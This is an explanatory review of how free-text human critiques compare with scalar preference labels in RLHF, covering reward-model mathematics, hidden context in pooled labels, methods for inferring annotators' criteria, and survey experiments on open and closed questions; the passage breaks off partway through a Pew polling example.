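# What free-text human critiques capture that scalar preference labels miss

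## Preference labels, written critiques and survey questions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. It learns to write fluently, but it also reproduces harmful and biased material from that text. In RLHF, developers then show people several answers to the same request, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind.

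A preference label records which answer a person chose, or how they rated a single answer, without giving a reason. In a free-text critique, a person explains in their own words what is right or wrong with an answer, usually by naming faults, merits or fixes. Developers can train models on either, but they usually use labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists written feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail, and describes it as a richer signal that takes a more complicated set-up to collect. Whether critiques are worth the added complexity depends on what information they contain that labels lack, and on how much of it the trained model retains.

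### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord in under 100 words. Answer A is accurate but 160 words long. Answer B is short but cites a law that does not exist. An annotator, whom a company pays to judge answers, picks A. The preference label is "A is better". If the company also wants a critique, the annotator might write, "A is too long, but B invents a law".

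Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the standard pipeline into four steps. Annotators rank the answers. Where several people have judged the same answers, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developers then use the combined rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any answer, including answers nobody has judged. Finally they train the policy, the model that is to produce the answers, to score well. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards whatever scored highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so the quantity that the policy maximises is

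score of the answer − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Human judgment enters only at the start of all this. By the time the policy is learning, every verdict it receives comes from the reward model.

Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, which still come from the same comparisons.

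Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good letter, and because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces ask for a thumbs up or down, and some allow a tie. An early Anthropic interface offered an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with room for notes on the conversation. Training then reduced the eight points to a binary signal, so an annotator who slightly preferred the 160-word letter would have had the same effect on the reward model as one who strongly preferred it because the other letter contained an invented law.

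An answer can win a comparison without being good. Answer A wins even though it breaks the user's only explicit instruction.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Turning choices into scores requires some rule that connects the two. Most reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted chance that a person picks A is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher.

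Developers fit the reward model by scoring both answers in every labelled pair and adjusting the model's parameters to make the choices people made more probable. They do this by minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all the pairs, where r is the reward model's score. If the model starts by scoring the two landlord letters equally, the loss for the label "A is better" is 0.69. Widening the gap to two points in A's favour reduces the loss to 0.13. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to score answers by whatever features of the text best predict which one people chose.

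In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) relate this step to estimating latent utility, a hidden number for how much a person values something, which shows only through their choices. In this view, an annotator's impression of each letter is its true score plus random error, and the annotator picks the letter with the higher total. If the errors are independent and drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this gives exactly the sigmoid formula.

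The formula makes several assumptions that can fail for the landlord letters. It gives each answer to a given request a single number, so excess length and a false citation have to be weighed on one scale. It also requires the scores to be consistent across pairs. If people prefer letter A to B 73% of the time, and B to a third letter C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real annotators might instead prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

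The formula also gives every annotator the same underlying scores and treats disagreement as random error. If 60% of annotators always put accuracy first and choose A, while the other 40% always enforce the word limit and choose B, the fitted score gap between the letters is about 0.4. The gap would be the same if every annotator were unsure and picked A six times in ten. Liu and colleagues describe the feedback in RLHF as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous, but the basic formula does not model the heterogeneity.

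Finally, only the differences between scores affect predictions. Adding ten points to every letter's score changes no prediction, so a high score can show that a letter is better than the alternatives but not that it is good.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the approach back through Bentham's calculus of pleasures to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. They list its assumptions: that human preferences exist, that all of them can be quantified and measured, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy. A conversation has no such optimum, and people's preferences change with experience. Lambert and colleagues therefore treat a reward model as a target for optimisation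 rather than an accurate representation of human values. That reading is safer, but it leaves open how closely the target matches what people meant.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward model described so far is a scalar reward model, which developers train on preference labels or ratings to give each answer a single number. It is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of the next word. It might give letter A a score of 1.4 and letter B a score of 0.6. You can't tell from these scores whether B scored lower because of the invented law or because it was shorter.

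A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before giving its verdict. For the landlord letters, it might write that A exceeds the limit by 60 words, that B relies on a law that does not exist, and that A is therefore better. A reader can check each of those statements. But developers can train such a model on people's preference labels alone, by rewarding it whenever its verdict matches theirs. In that case no person supplied the reasons in the critique, and a correct verdict doesn't prove that the annotators would recognise those reasons as their own.

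Models also replace people at the labelling stage. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the responses. In a variant called Constitutional AI, it applies written principles that people have chosen. Coyne notes that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and that early studies found it worked about as well or better on benchmarks. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. A result about "feedback" or "critiques" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether people or models wrote them.

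Comparing labels with text requires a measure other than agreement with the labels themselves. Alignment fidelity, which is not a standard term in the field, means how closely a trained model's behaviour matches what the people giving feedback would endorse, for the reasons they would give, including on cases they never judged. Suppose developers train two policies on labels like "A is better", and one learns not to invent laws while the other learns that longer letters are preferred. Both policies fit the label, and on many similar pairs nobody could tell them apart. Then a user asks for a notice of no more than 50 words. The first policy writes an accurate notice of 45 words and the second writes an accurate one of 160. The annotator who chose letter A, but thought it too long, would endorse only the shorter notice. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that enter preference data and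 can pass into the finished model.

The critique would have helped here because it describes the winning letter as too long. However, "A is too long, but B invents a law" gives one fault in each letter without indicating which is worse, so a developer who had only the critique would have to infer the verdict that the label records.

### Annotation as a kind of survey

Survey researchers face the same choice between closed and open questions. A closed question, such as "Which letter is better, A or B?", asks the respondent to choose from options that the researcher supplies. An open question, such as "What is right or wrong with these letters?", invites an answer in the respondent's own words. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argued in *Position* that survey methodology could improve the data used to train AI models, and observed that few machine-learning researchers have been taught how to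 collect data.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) go further in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, arguing that RLHF is already partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a model may and may not produce. They argue that current practice falls short of established survey standards on construct validity, population definition, aggregation and interpretation. Their evidence includes a critical reading of OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards. These documents show what the company has disclosed, but are only indirect evidence of what it does. The paper also criticizes how little OpenAI discloses.

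An item has construct validity if it measures what its designers think it measures. Annotators commonly judge answers on "helpfulness", but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one annotator may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will look perfectly reliable on a repeat test, even though the designers had something else in mind. With the landlord letters, one person could choose A for its extra detail and another because a letter with a fake law in it is useless to send, and their labels would be identical. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several remedies, including qualitative study of how annotators interpret the criteria. Free-text critiques would provide some of that evidence as a by-product, if people write down their real reasons.

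Defining a population means deciding whose views the results should represent. Coyne recounts that the researchers behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A poll that excluded respondents for disagreeing with the pollster would represent its population poorly. *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), an essay from CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, extends this criticism to the whole field, arguing that companies screen people for agreeable preferences, tell them what their preferences should mean, and then fit a model of the company's own design to the result.

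D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF pipelines filter out disagreement among annotators or collapse it when aggregating their labels. If three out of five annotators pick A, a developer can train on "A" or on "60% for A". Coyne argues that the choice should depend on the question. A majority verdict may be good enough for a matter of fact, but when the question is about a community's standards, the finding is how its members split. All of this affects how to interpret the labels, because "people prefer A" is a much larger claim than "screened contractors, following company guidelines, mostly chose A".

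### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

Annotators are workers, and companies tell them how to do the job. Lambert describes vendor contracts with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and detailed instructions covering many corner cases; a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. The InstructGPT researchers answered their annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coaching respondents through the hard questions would ruin an opinion survey, but a company that wants its own standards applied consistently has good reason to coach its annotators. Not all companies coach well. A short course offered to members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) described common practice as a PDF of instructions with no feedback or questions, an immediate start on live work, and quality checks once the data are in.

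Annotators also judge a text in front of them and can check some of its properties, such as the number of words in letter A, whereas an opinion survey may ask about a policy the respondent has never considered. Ghafouri and colleagues mainly argue that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences, but they concede that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question, and that preferences are probably stable when the outputs clearly differ in quality. Their doubts and their evidence of inconsistent ratings concern value-laden judgments such as harmfulness. Findings from opinion research should therefore apply better to disputes about whether an answer is offensive than to disputes about whether it keeps to a word limit.

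How much survey standards matter depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They may supply evidence about facts or about a community's views. Or they may hold some authority of their own, like a small legislature for the public. A representative sample is essential if annotators hold authority, and it is the natural choice if they supply evidence about a community's views. It is irrelevant if they extend the designers' judgment, and expertise matters more if they supply evidence about facts. High agreement between annotators is a common test of data quality, but it makes sense only when there is a single standard to converge on, either the designers' judgment or the facts.

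Judging the landlord letters mixes these roles. Someone who knows housing law should judge whether the cited law exists, and the user, or people like the user, should judge how much 60 surplus words matter. A critique keeps these judgments separate instead of combining them as a preference label does. This fits Coyne's main recommendation that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and handle each on its own terms.

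The roles also determine whose wishes a faithful model would follow. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On those terms, an annotator's critique that departs from the guidelines is a mistake to correct, even if it is sincere, whereas developers should be collecting such critiques if annotators speak for the public.

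## How much of a judgment a label carries

A preference label has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information, enough to settle one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from this limit in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, where they note that each attempt by the model typically earns one binary reward or preference label, which reveals very little about what went wrong or how to fix it. They place written feedback between that single bit and a full demonstration of the right answer, which is more informative but costly to collect. A finer rating scale can also carry more information than a binary label. An eight-point scale can carry up to three bits, and developers who reduce it to a binary choice discard up to two of them.

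### Noise, repetition and length

Annotators make mistakes, and mistakes lower the ceiling. Suppose two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, a plausible figure for this kind of work. Assume that every pair has a right answer, that both annotators err at the same rate e, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.70,

which gives e ≈ 0.18. The uncertainty that remains after seeing a label with an 18% error rate is the binary entropy,

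H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 bits.

The label therefore carries at most 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits of information about which answer is better, and less if one answer was the obvious favourite before anyone judged the pair.

Developers can buy more labels for the same pair, and a majority vote of five such annotators would be wrong only about 5% of the time. But repeated labels can't yield more than one bit in total about which answer is better, because there are only two possibilities. Learning why an annotator chose as they did takes more information. If there were 32 equally likely reasons for an annotator's choices, identifying the right one would take five bits, or at least 16 labels at 0.31 bits each, even with perfectly chosen pairs.

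Like the Bradley-Terry formula, the calculation treats disagreement among annotators as error. But when annotators apply different standards, there is no single right answer.

A free-text critique can carry more than one bit, but its length is a poor measure of how informative it is. Forty words of English take perhaps a few hundred bits to store, and most of those bits encode phrasing, or facts the developer can check without help, such as the number of words in a letter. A critique is informative to the extent that it narrows down the criteria the annotator might have used. "A is better because overall I found it the more helpful of the two" adds almost nothing to the label, while "B invents a law" identifies a specific fault in four words.

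### Several reasons for one choice

In the landlord example, the annotator chose letter A, which is long and accurate, over letter B, which is short and contains an invented law. The rules "longer is better" and "accuracy outweighs brevity" both predict this choice, so the label is not enough to tell them apart. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. The critique, "A is too long, but B invents a law", rules out "longer is better", because someone who wanted length would not list it as a fault.

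A small model makes the difference countable. Suppose the annotator scores a letter as

r = w₁ × length + w₂ × accuracy,

with the two features scaled so that A exceeds B by one unit on each. The label implies only that w₁ + w₂ > 0, which leaves half of all the possible directions for the pair of weights. The critique implies that w₁ is negative and w₂ positive, which leaves a quarter. The two together also require w₂ to be larger than the size of w₁, which leaves an eighth. If all directions were equally likely to begin with, the label supplies one bit, the critique two, and the combination three. The critique gives the sign of each weight and the label shows which weight is larger, so neither makes the other redundant. With 30 features instead of two, an error-free label would still only halve the possibilities, while each fault or merit that the annotator named could halve them again.

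What annotators leave out can also be informative. In the mushroom-foraging example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a user who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape may be implying that weight does not matter. That inference is safe only if people mention everything they care about, which hurried annotators may not do.

A guess at the reason behind a preference label can easily be wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators explained their preferences. The user had written, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely said that they did not understand. The annotator preferred the longer one, which named the two nonsense words and asked for context. The annotator's written reason was about tone. The shorter answer had asked the user to rephrase "in English",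 which the annotator found snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the label could easily have guessed that the annotator wanted more detail.

### Hidden context

The example so far has had one annotator, but real datasets pool labels from many, which hides another kind of information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who the annotator was, which instructions they were following, and any lapses of judgment.

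When developers fit the standard Bradley-Terry model to pairwise preference labels, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of head-to-head comparisons they win. The proof of this result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer.

Pooling labels from annotators with different priorities can produce a ranking that none of them holds. Suppose a third landlord letter, C, is accurate and within the word limit but leaves out a useful detail. 60% of annotators want an accurate and complete letter and rank the three A, C, B. The other 40% insist on the word limit and rank them C, B, A. In the pooled data, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other letters. C wins 40% against A and 100% against B, an average of 70%. B wins 40% against A and none against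 C, an average of 20%. The reward model therefore learns the order C, A, B.

C may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose the rule that selected it. The result also depends on which other letters were in the data. Without B, A would beat C by 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group falsely claimed to prefer B to C, A would come first.

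Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' preferences. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth ten points to each of the 20% of users who need it, and wastes time worth one point for each of the other 80%. Including it then gains 1.2 points per user on average, yet 80% of the labels go against it, because a binary label does not record how much a choice matters. The researchers prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot identify which answer has the higher average value. They also show that labels do rank answers by average value if hidden context, such as a user's income, adds the same kind of random variation to every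 answer. Labels can fail on topics like the Pell Grant, where hidden context affects some answers far more than others.

They tested the idea on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgments, one on the harmlessness judgments, and one on both, then used all three to score answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52% of cases, the harmlessness model in 4%, and the combined model in 25%. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at predicting which of two answers people had found more helpful.

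Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The drop showed that something was missing from the combined data, even though the model had no record of which instruction each annotator had followed. In another version, judging answers by the low end of their range reduced the combined model's jailbreak rate from 25% to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

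Labels can show that people are applying conflicting criteria, but not what those criteria are. A developer who sees a wide range of scores for an answer still has to read the examples or ask the annotators to find out why.

### When language feedback speeds up learning

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct mathematical argument for text. In its set-up, a learner repeatedly takes an action, such as writing a letter, and receives feedback in words. Each action also has a numerical reward, which the learner never sees. A hypothesis is a description detailed enough to determine both the reward of every action and the feedback that would follow it. "This person puts accuracy first and dislikes surplus words" could be part of one. The learner must eliminate hypotheses until it knows what to do.

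Their guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, and they rest on three assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the learner can work out how good each action would be.
- The learner can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with a piece of feedback. This check need not prove the hypothesis true, only detect a conflict.
- The feedback is unbiased. It may be noisy, but on average no false hypothesis fits it better than the true one does.

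Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which feedback on the earlier ones still leaves the next one's reward in doubt. When it is small, each piece of feedback removes a lot of uncertainty. Their main example is a problem with L steps and S possible moves at each step, where the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table gives the growth rates for five steps with ten possible moves each, ignoring constant factors.

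| Feedback after each attempt | Growth in difficulty | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

A learner that gets only a pass or fail has to search whole sequences, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. If it also knows where the first mistake is, it can solve the problem one step at a time and avoid that exponential growth.

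That gap does not transfer directly to preference labels, because the reward in the example is all-or-nothing. An answer with four correct steps scores the same as an answer with none. If the reward counted correct steps, the learner could vary one step at a time and would need roughly S × L attempts, about as many as it needs when told where the first mistake is. A person who picks the answer with fewer mistakes from two imperfect ones gives similar guidance. The example therefore establishes that critiques have a large advantage over pass-or-fail verdicts on long tasks, and a smaller and less certain one over comparisons.

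Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from the reward itself if the feedback distinguishes between any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. The landlord critique doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't show which fault matters more. Adding the label removes the ambiguity for this pair.

The theory also shows that length alone does not make feedback informative, since random text leaves the difficulty infinite however long it is. Song and colleagues note that the usual objective for training a model over several turns would still make sense if the feedback were replaced with meaningless tokens, so a policy may learn to ignore even good feedback.

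In practice, the assumption most likely to fail is that the learner interprets the feedback correctly. Xu and colleagues use language models to propose hypotheses and score actions, and acknowledge that it is uncertain how well current models can do this. Their algorithm earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper, where the game supplies the feedback and its meaning is usually clear. It is harder to test a hypothesis against an annotator's comment such as "too stiff" or "a bit much".

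*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption. Its method, TRACE, tests each interpretation of the feedback before acting on it. On a movie-recommendation task, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time when it could have 20 outputs evaluated and 86% with 60, while the prompting methods it was compared with reached at most 42% and 48%. When the experimenters corrupted some of the interpretations, TRACE also did better than simply accumulating them, as long as it could still reliably detect the false ones. These were controlled tasks, in which a false interpretation eventually conflicts with later feedback. When an annotator writes one critique and moves on to the next pair, the developer has no later feedback that could expose a misreading.

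### Reading criteria out of many labels

Developers train on many labels. At 0.31 bits each, a dataset of 160,000 labels, about the size of Anthropic's public one, could carry some 50,000 bits, which is ample for estimating a few dozen weights. Many labels can also distinguish between rules that a single label cannot. Given enough pairs of equally accurate letters that differ in length, annotators who dislike padding will keep choosing the shorter one, and the rule "longer is better" will stop fitting the data. On this view, the labels already contain people's criteria, so collecting critiques is an expensive way to get the same information.

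Labels can reveal a preference only if the paired answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, no number of labels will reveal whether people like formality. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates measurable preferences, the ways in which the paired answers in a dataset differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer people chose.

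The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses data using a few active features at a time, then reduces each difference to about four out of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on examples where the feature has a high value, and a second model checks the description against new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

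Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, often because users preferred toxic content to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 9% to 46%, with no loss on other tests.

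A feature can predict annotators' preferences without being the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues thought this was probably because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Dislike of environmentalism was a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned the association could penalise the topic even where it is relevant. A written comment such as "I didn't ask about this" would have made the annotator's reason clear.

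Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the features active in that pair. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the autoencoder finds the active features from the two answers alone, without using the label. A match therefore shows that the annotator mentioned a difference the autoencoder had also detected, not that the method inferred from the choice which difference had mattered.

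Movva and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their features cause people's preferences. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. That could leave out a lot. With the landlord letters, for example, the method would easily detect that A is longer but might well miss that B's law does not exist.

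#### Principles written by a language model

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) produces whole rules instead of features. It reverses Constitutional AI by starting from a set of labels and looking for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to reproduce them. The method shows a model each pair with its label and asks for principles that could explain the choice. It then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each one predicts the labels. The best few form the constitution.

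The method recovered rules that the experimenters had planted in artificial data, such as preferring cats to dogs. Human data is harder to test on because language models already predict common preferences. On the AlpacaEval dataset, which has labels from four annotators per pair, a model following the constitution did about as well as the same model without one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label so that the labels would conflict with the model's own preferences. With the full dataset, the constitution raised agreement with the reversed labels from 34% to 61%, showing that the principles contained information about the labels.

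A principle that predicts annotators' choices may not be their reason for making them. One of the tested principles was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to in data from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, and 58% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and about 1,400 people from varied backgrounds. Hardly anyone would give excessive length as a reason for liking an answer. Longer answers probably tended to have something else that people wanted, as letter A did. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish whether annotators used the principles, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

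Later work supports this. Movva and colleagues ran their own method and inverse constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from inverse constitutional AI. When they combined the two lists, each still contributed predictors that the other lacked, so the same labels had produced two different partial explanations. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) improved the original algorithm on every dataset tested, but still had difficulty extracting principles from pairs whose answers differed only subtly, which are also the pairs where an outsider would most need an annotator's explanation.

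#### Values in the text of the answers

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which human values appear in the data. They drew up a list of seven values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers assigned one value to each of 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset. They then trained a classifier on those codes and applied it to three complete datasets. Information seeking and wisdom or knowledge dominated, while justice and rights came last in all three.

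These figures describe what the conversations are about. In Anthropic's data, the classifier assigned wisdom or knowledge to 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.76% of both. Because these values are as common, or nearly as common, in the rejected texts, they cannot explain, on the whole, why annotators preferred the chosen ones. The design also made a difference hard to find. The chosen and rejected texts are identical up to the last reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens, or word fragments, of each, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the part that differed. Developers can use the audit to learn that their data contains little about justice, but not to recover the annotators' criteria.

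### Asking people about the inferred reasons

The methods above infer criteria without consulting the people who made the choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the inferences. It illustrates the difficulty of inferring reasons from choices with the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student liked Brown's small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet, but the standard preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

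Language models do have some of that common sense, so Wojtowicz and colleagues use one to supply it. The model writes possible reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a short list of dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films. It then scores the options on each dimension. People's actual choices determine only the weights on these dimensions. Because the reasons all come from the model, a consideration it doesn't generate cannot appear in anyone's profile.

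In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. Restricting the preference model to the ten named dimensions improved its predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. This large gain from so few labels supports the claim that labels reveal more when a model starts with sensible assumptions about what people care about. It does not confirm that the named dimensions are people's real reasons, because ten unnamed statistical dimensions, picked only because the options varied most along them, predicted film choices about equally well.

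After each choice, some participants also saw three statements about what the model had inferred from it. One group could keep or remove each statement, and another could adjust it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". For moral dilemmas, these corrections raised accuracy by a further 4.5 and 2.3 points respectively. For films, the five-level scale added 2.6 points, while keeping or removing statements produced no measurable gain. The gains suggest that people knew things about their own preferences that their choices had not yet revealed. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices and helped less as choices accumulated, as one would expect if corrections and choices provide some of the same information.

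Participants made these corrections by editing a model's statements and could not add reasons of their own. The experiments did not cover the judgments that RLHF relies on. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to chatbot answers, without human participants, 15 named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, whereas ten dimensions captured about 15% for dilemmas or films. Answers to open-ended requests seem to differ in too many ways for a short list to cover.

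Bell and colleagues start instead from reasons that people wrote. Their method resembles inverse constitutional AI, except that the language model rewrites the HelpSteer2 annotators' explanations as principles instead of inferring explanations from the labels. They add principles drawn from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from labels alone, both for their own use and for governing AI more widely. The preferred constitution used both the annotators' reasons and the general statements, so the preference may be due as much to the statements as to the reasons. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on standard benchmarks, although the one trained on people's reasons and values put visibly more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

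Bell and colleagues added the general statements because written reasons share one limitation with labels. Annotators respond to the answers in front of them, so if a model already avoids insults, few critiques will mention insults. The HelpSteer2 explanations were mostly about directness and helpfulness. Fairness, safety and tone came up much more often in PRISM, where people described what they wanted before seeing any answers.

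## Survey experiments on open and closed questions

The HelpSteer2 explanations and the PRISM statements came from different people, so comparing them does not show how much the question itself mattered. Survey researchers isolate the effect of a question with split-sample experiments, in which they divide a sample at random, ask each group a different version of the question, and compare the answers. Because the groups are assigned at random, they should hold similar opinions, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the question.

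These experiments test the consistency of answers, not their accuracy. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) explains that a factual question, such as one about someone's hourly pay, has a true answer that researchers can in principle find elsewhere, but an opinion question does not. If two versions give different results, researchers learn that the wording matters, but usually not which version is better.

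Annotators make both kinds of judgment. Developers could test how accurately annotators report factual errors by planting known errors in some letters and counting how many annotators report them on a checklist and how many in a critique.

Respondents in the survey experiments were members of the public answering questions about work, politics and similar subjects. They were not judging a model's answers, so applying any of the results to annotators is an inference.

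### What people want from a job

In an experiment published in 1979 and summarised by Kalton and Schuman, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people, "What would you most prefer in a job?" One group answered in their own words, and the other chose from five options on a card. Coders then sorted the open answers into categories, some of which roughly matched the options on the card.

| Option on the card | Chose it from the card | Volunteered something similar |
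|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat fewer |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Anything else | about 1% | nearly 60% |

The open answers included pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%), good working conditions (14.9%) and satisfaction or liking the job (17.0%), none of which was on the card. People who had the card almost never gave an answer that wasn't on it.

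The answer categories may explain some of the gap. A person who says "I want to like my job" might well pick "a feeling of accomplishment" when shown the card, because it is the nearest option. The card would then have made a vague answer more specific without changing what the person wanted, and the specific answer may not be what the person meant.

Schuman and Presser suspected that they had written a poor list of options. They built a new one from the open answers and ran two more experiments. The new options covered only 58% of the open responses in these experiments, and the two formats still gave different percentages for the categories they shared.

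The question format also changed the apparent differences between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the later two, people with more education chose job security from the list less often, but the open answers again showed no clear pattern. These results contradict the assumption that comparisons between groups hold up even when wording changes the percentages, which Schuman and Presser called form-resistant correlation. Survey analysts often rely on this assumption when they accept that percentages depend on wording. A developer comparing what older and younger annotators value might likewise reach different conclusions from a checklist than from critiques.

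A plain preference label lists no reasons, so it cannot steer annotators towards one. The results on work values apply more directly to annotation forms that ask people to tick faults such as "too long", "factual error" or "wrong tone", with a box for anything else. If annotators treat that list as respondents treated the card, few will use the last box even when many have some other complaint, so a nearly empty box would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

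### The issue that decided a vote

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran a similar experiment after the 2008 presidential election. It interviewed 1,500 voters by telephone from 6 to 9 November, using two forms of the questionnaire, given to 744 and 756 people. *Writing Survey Questions* (Pew Research Center, 2021) gives the wording: "What one issue mattered most to you in deciding how you voted for president?" On one form, interviewers read out five issues in random order, and voters could name something else. On the other, voters answered in their own words.

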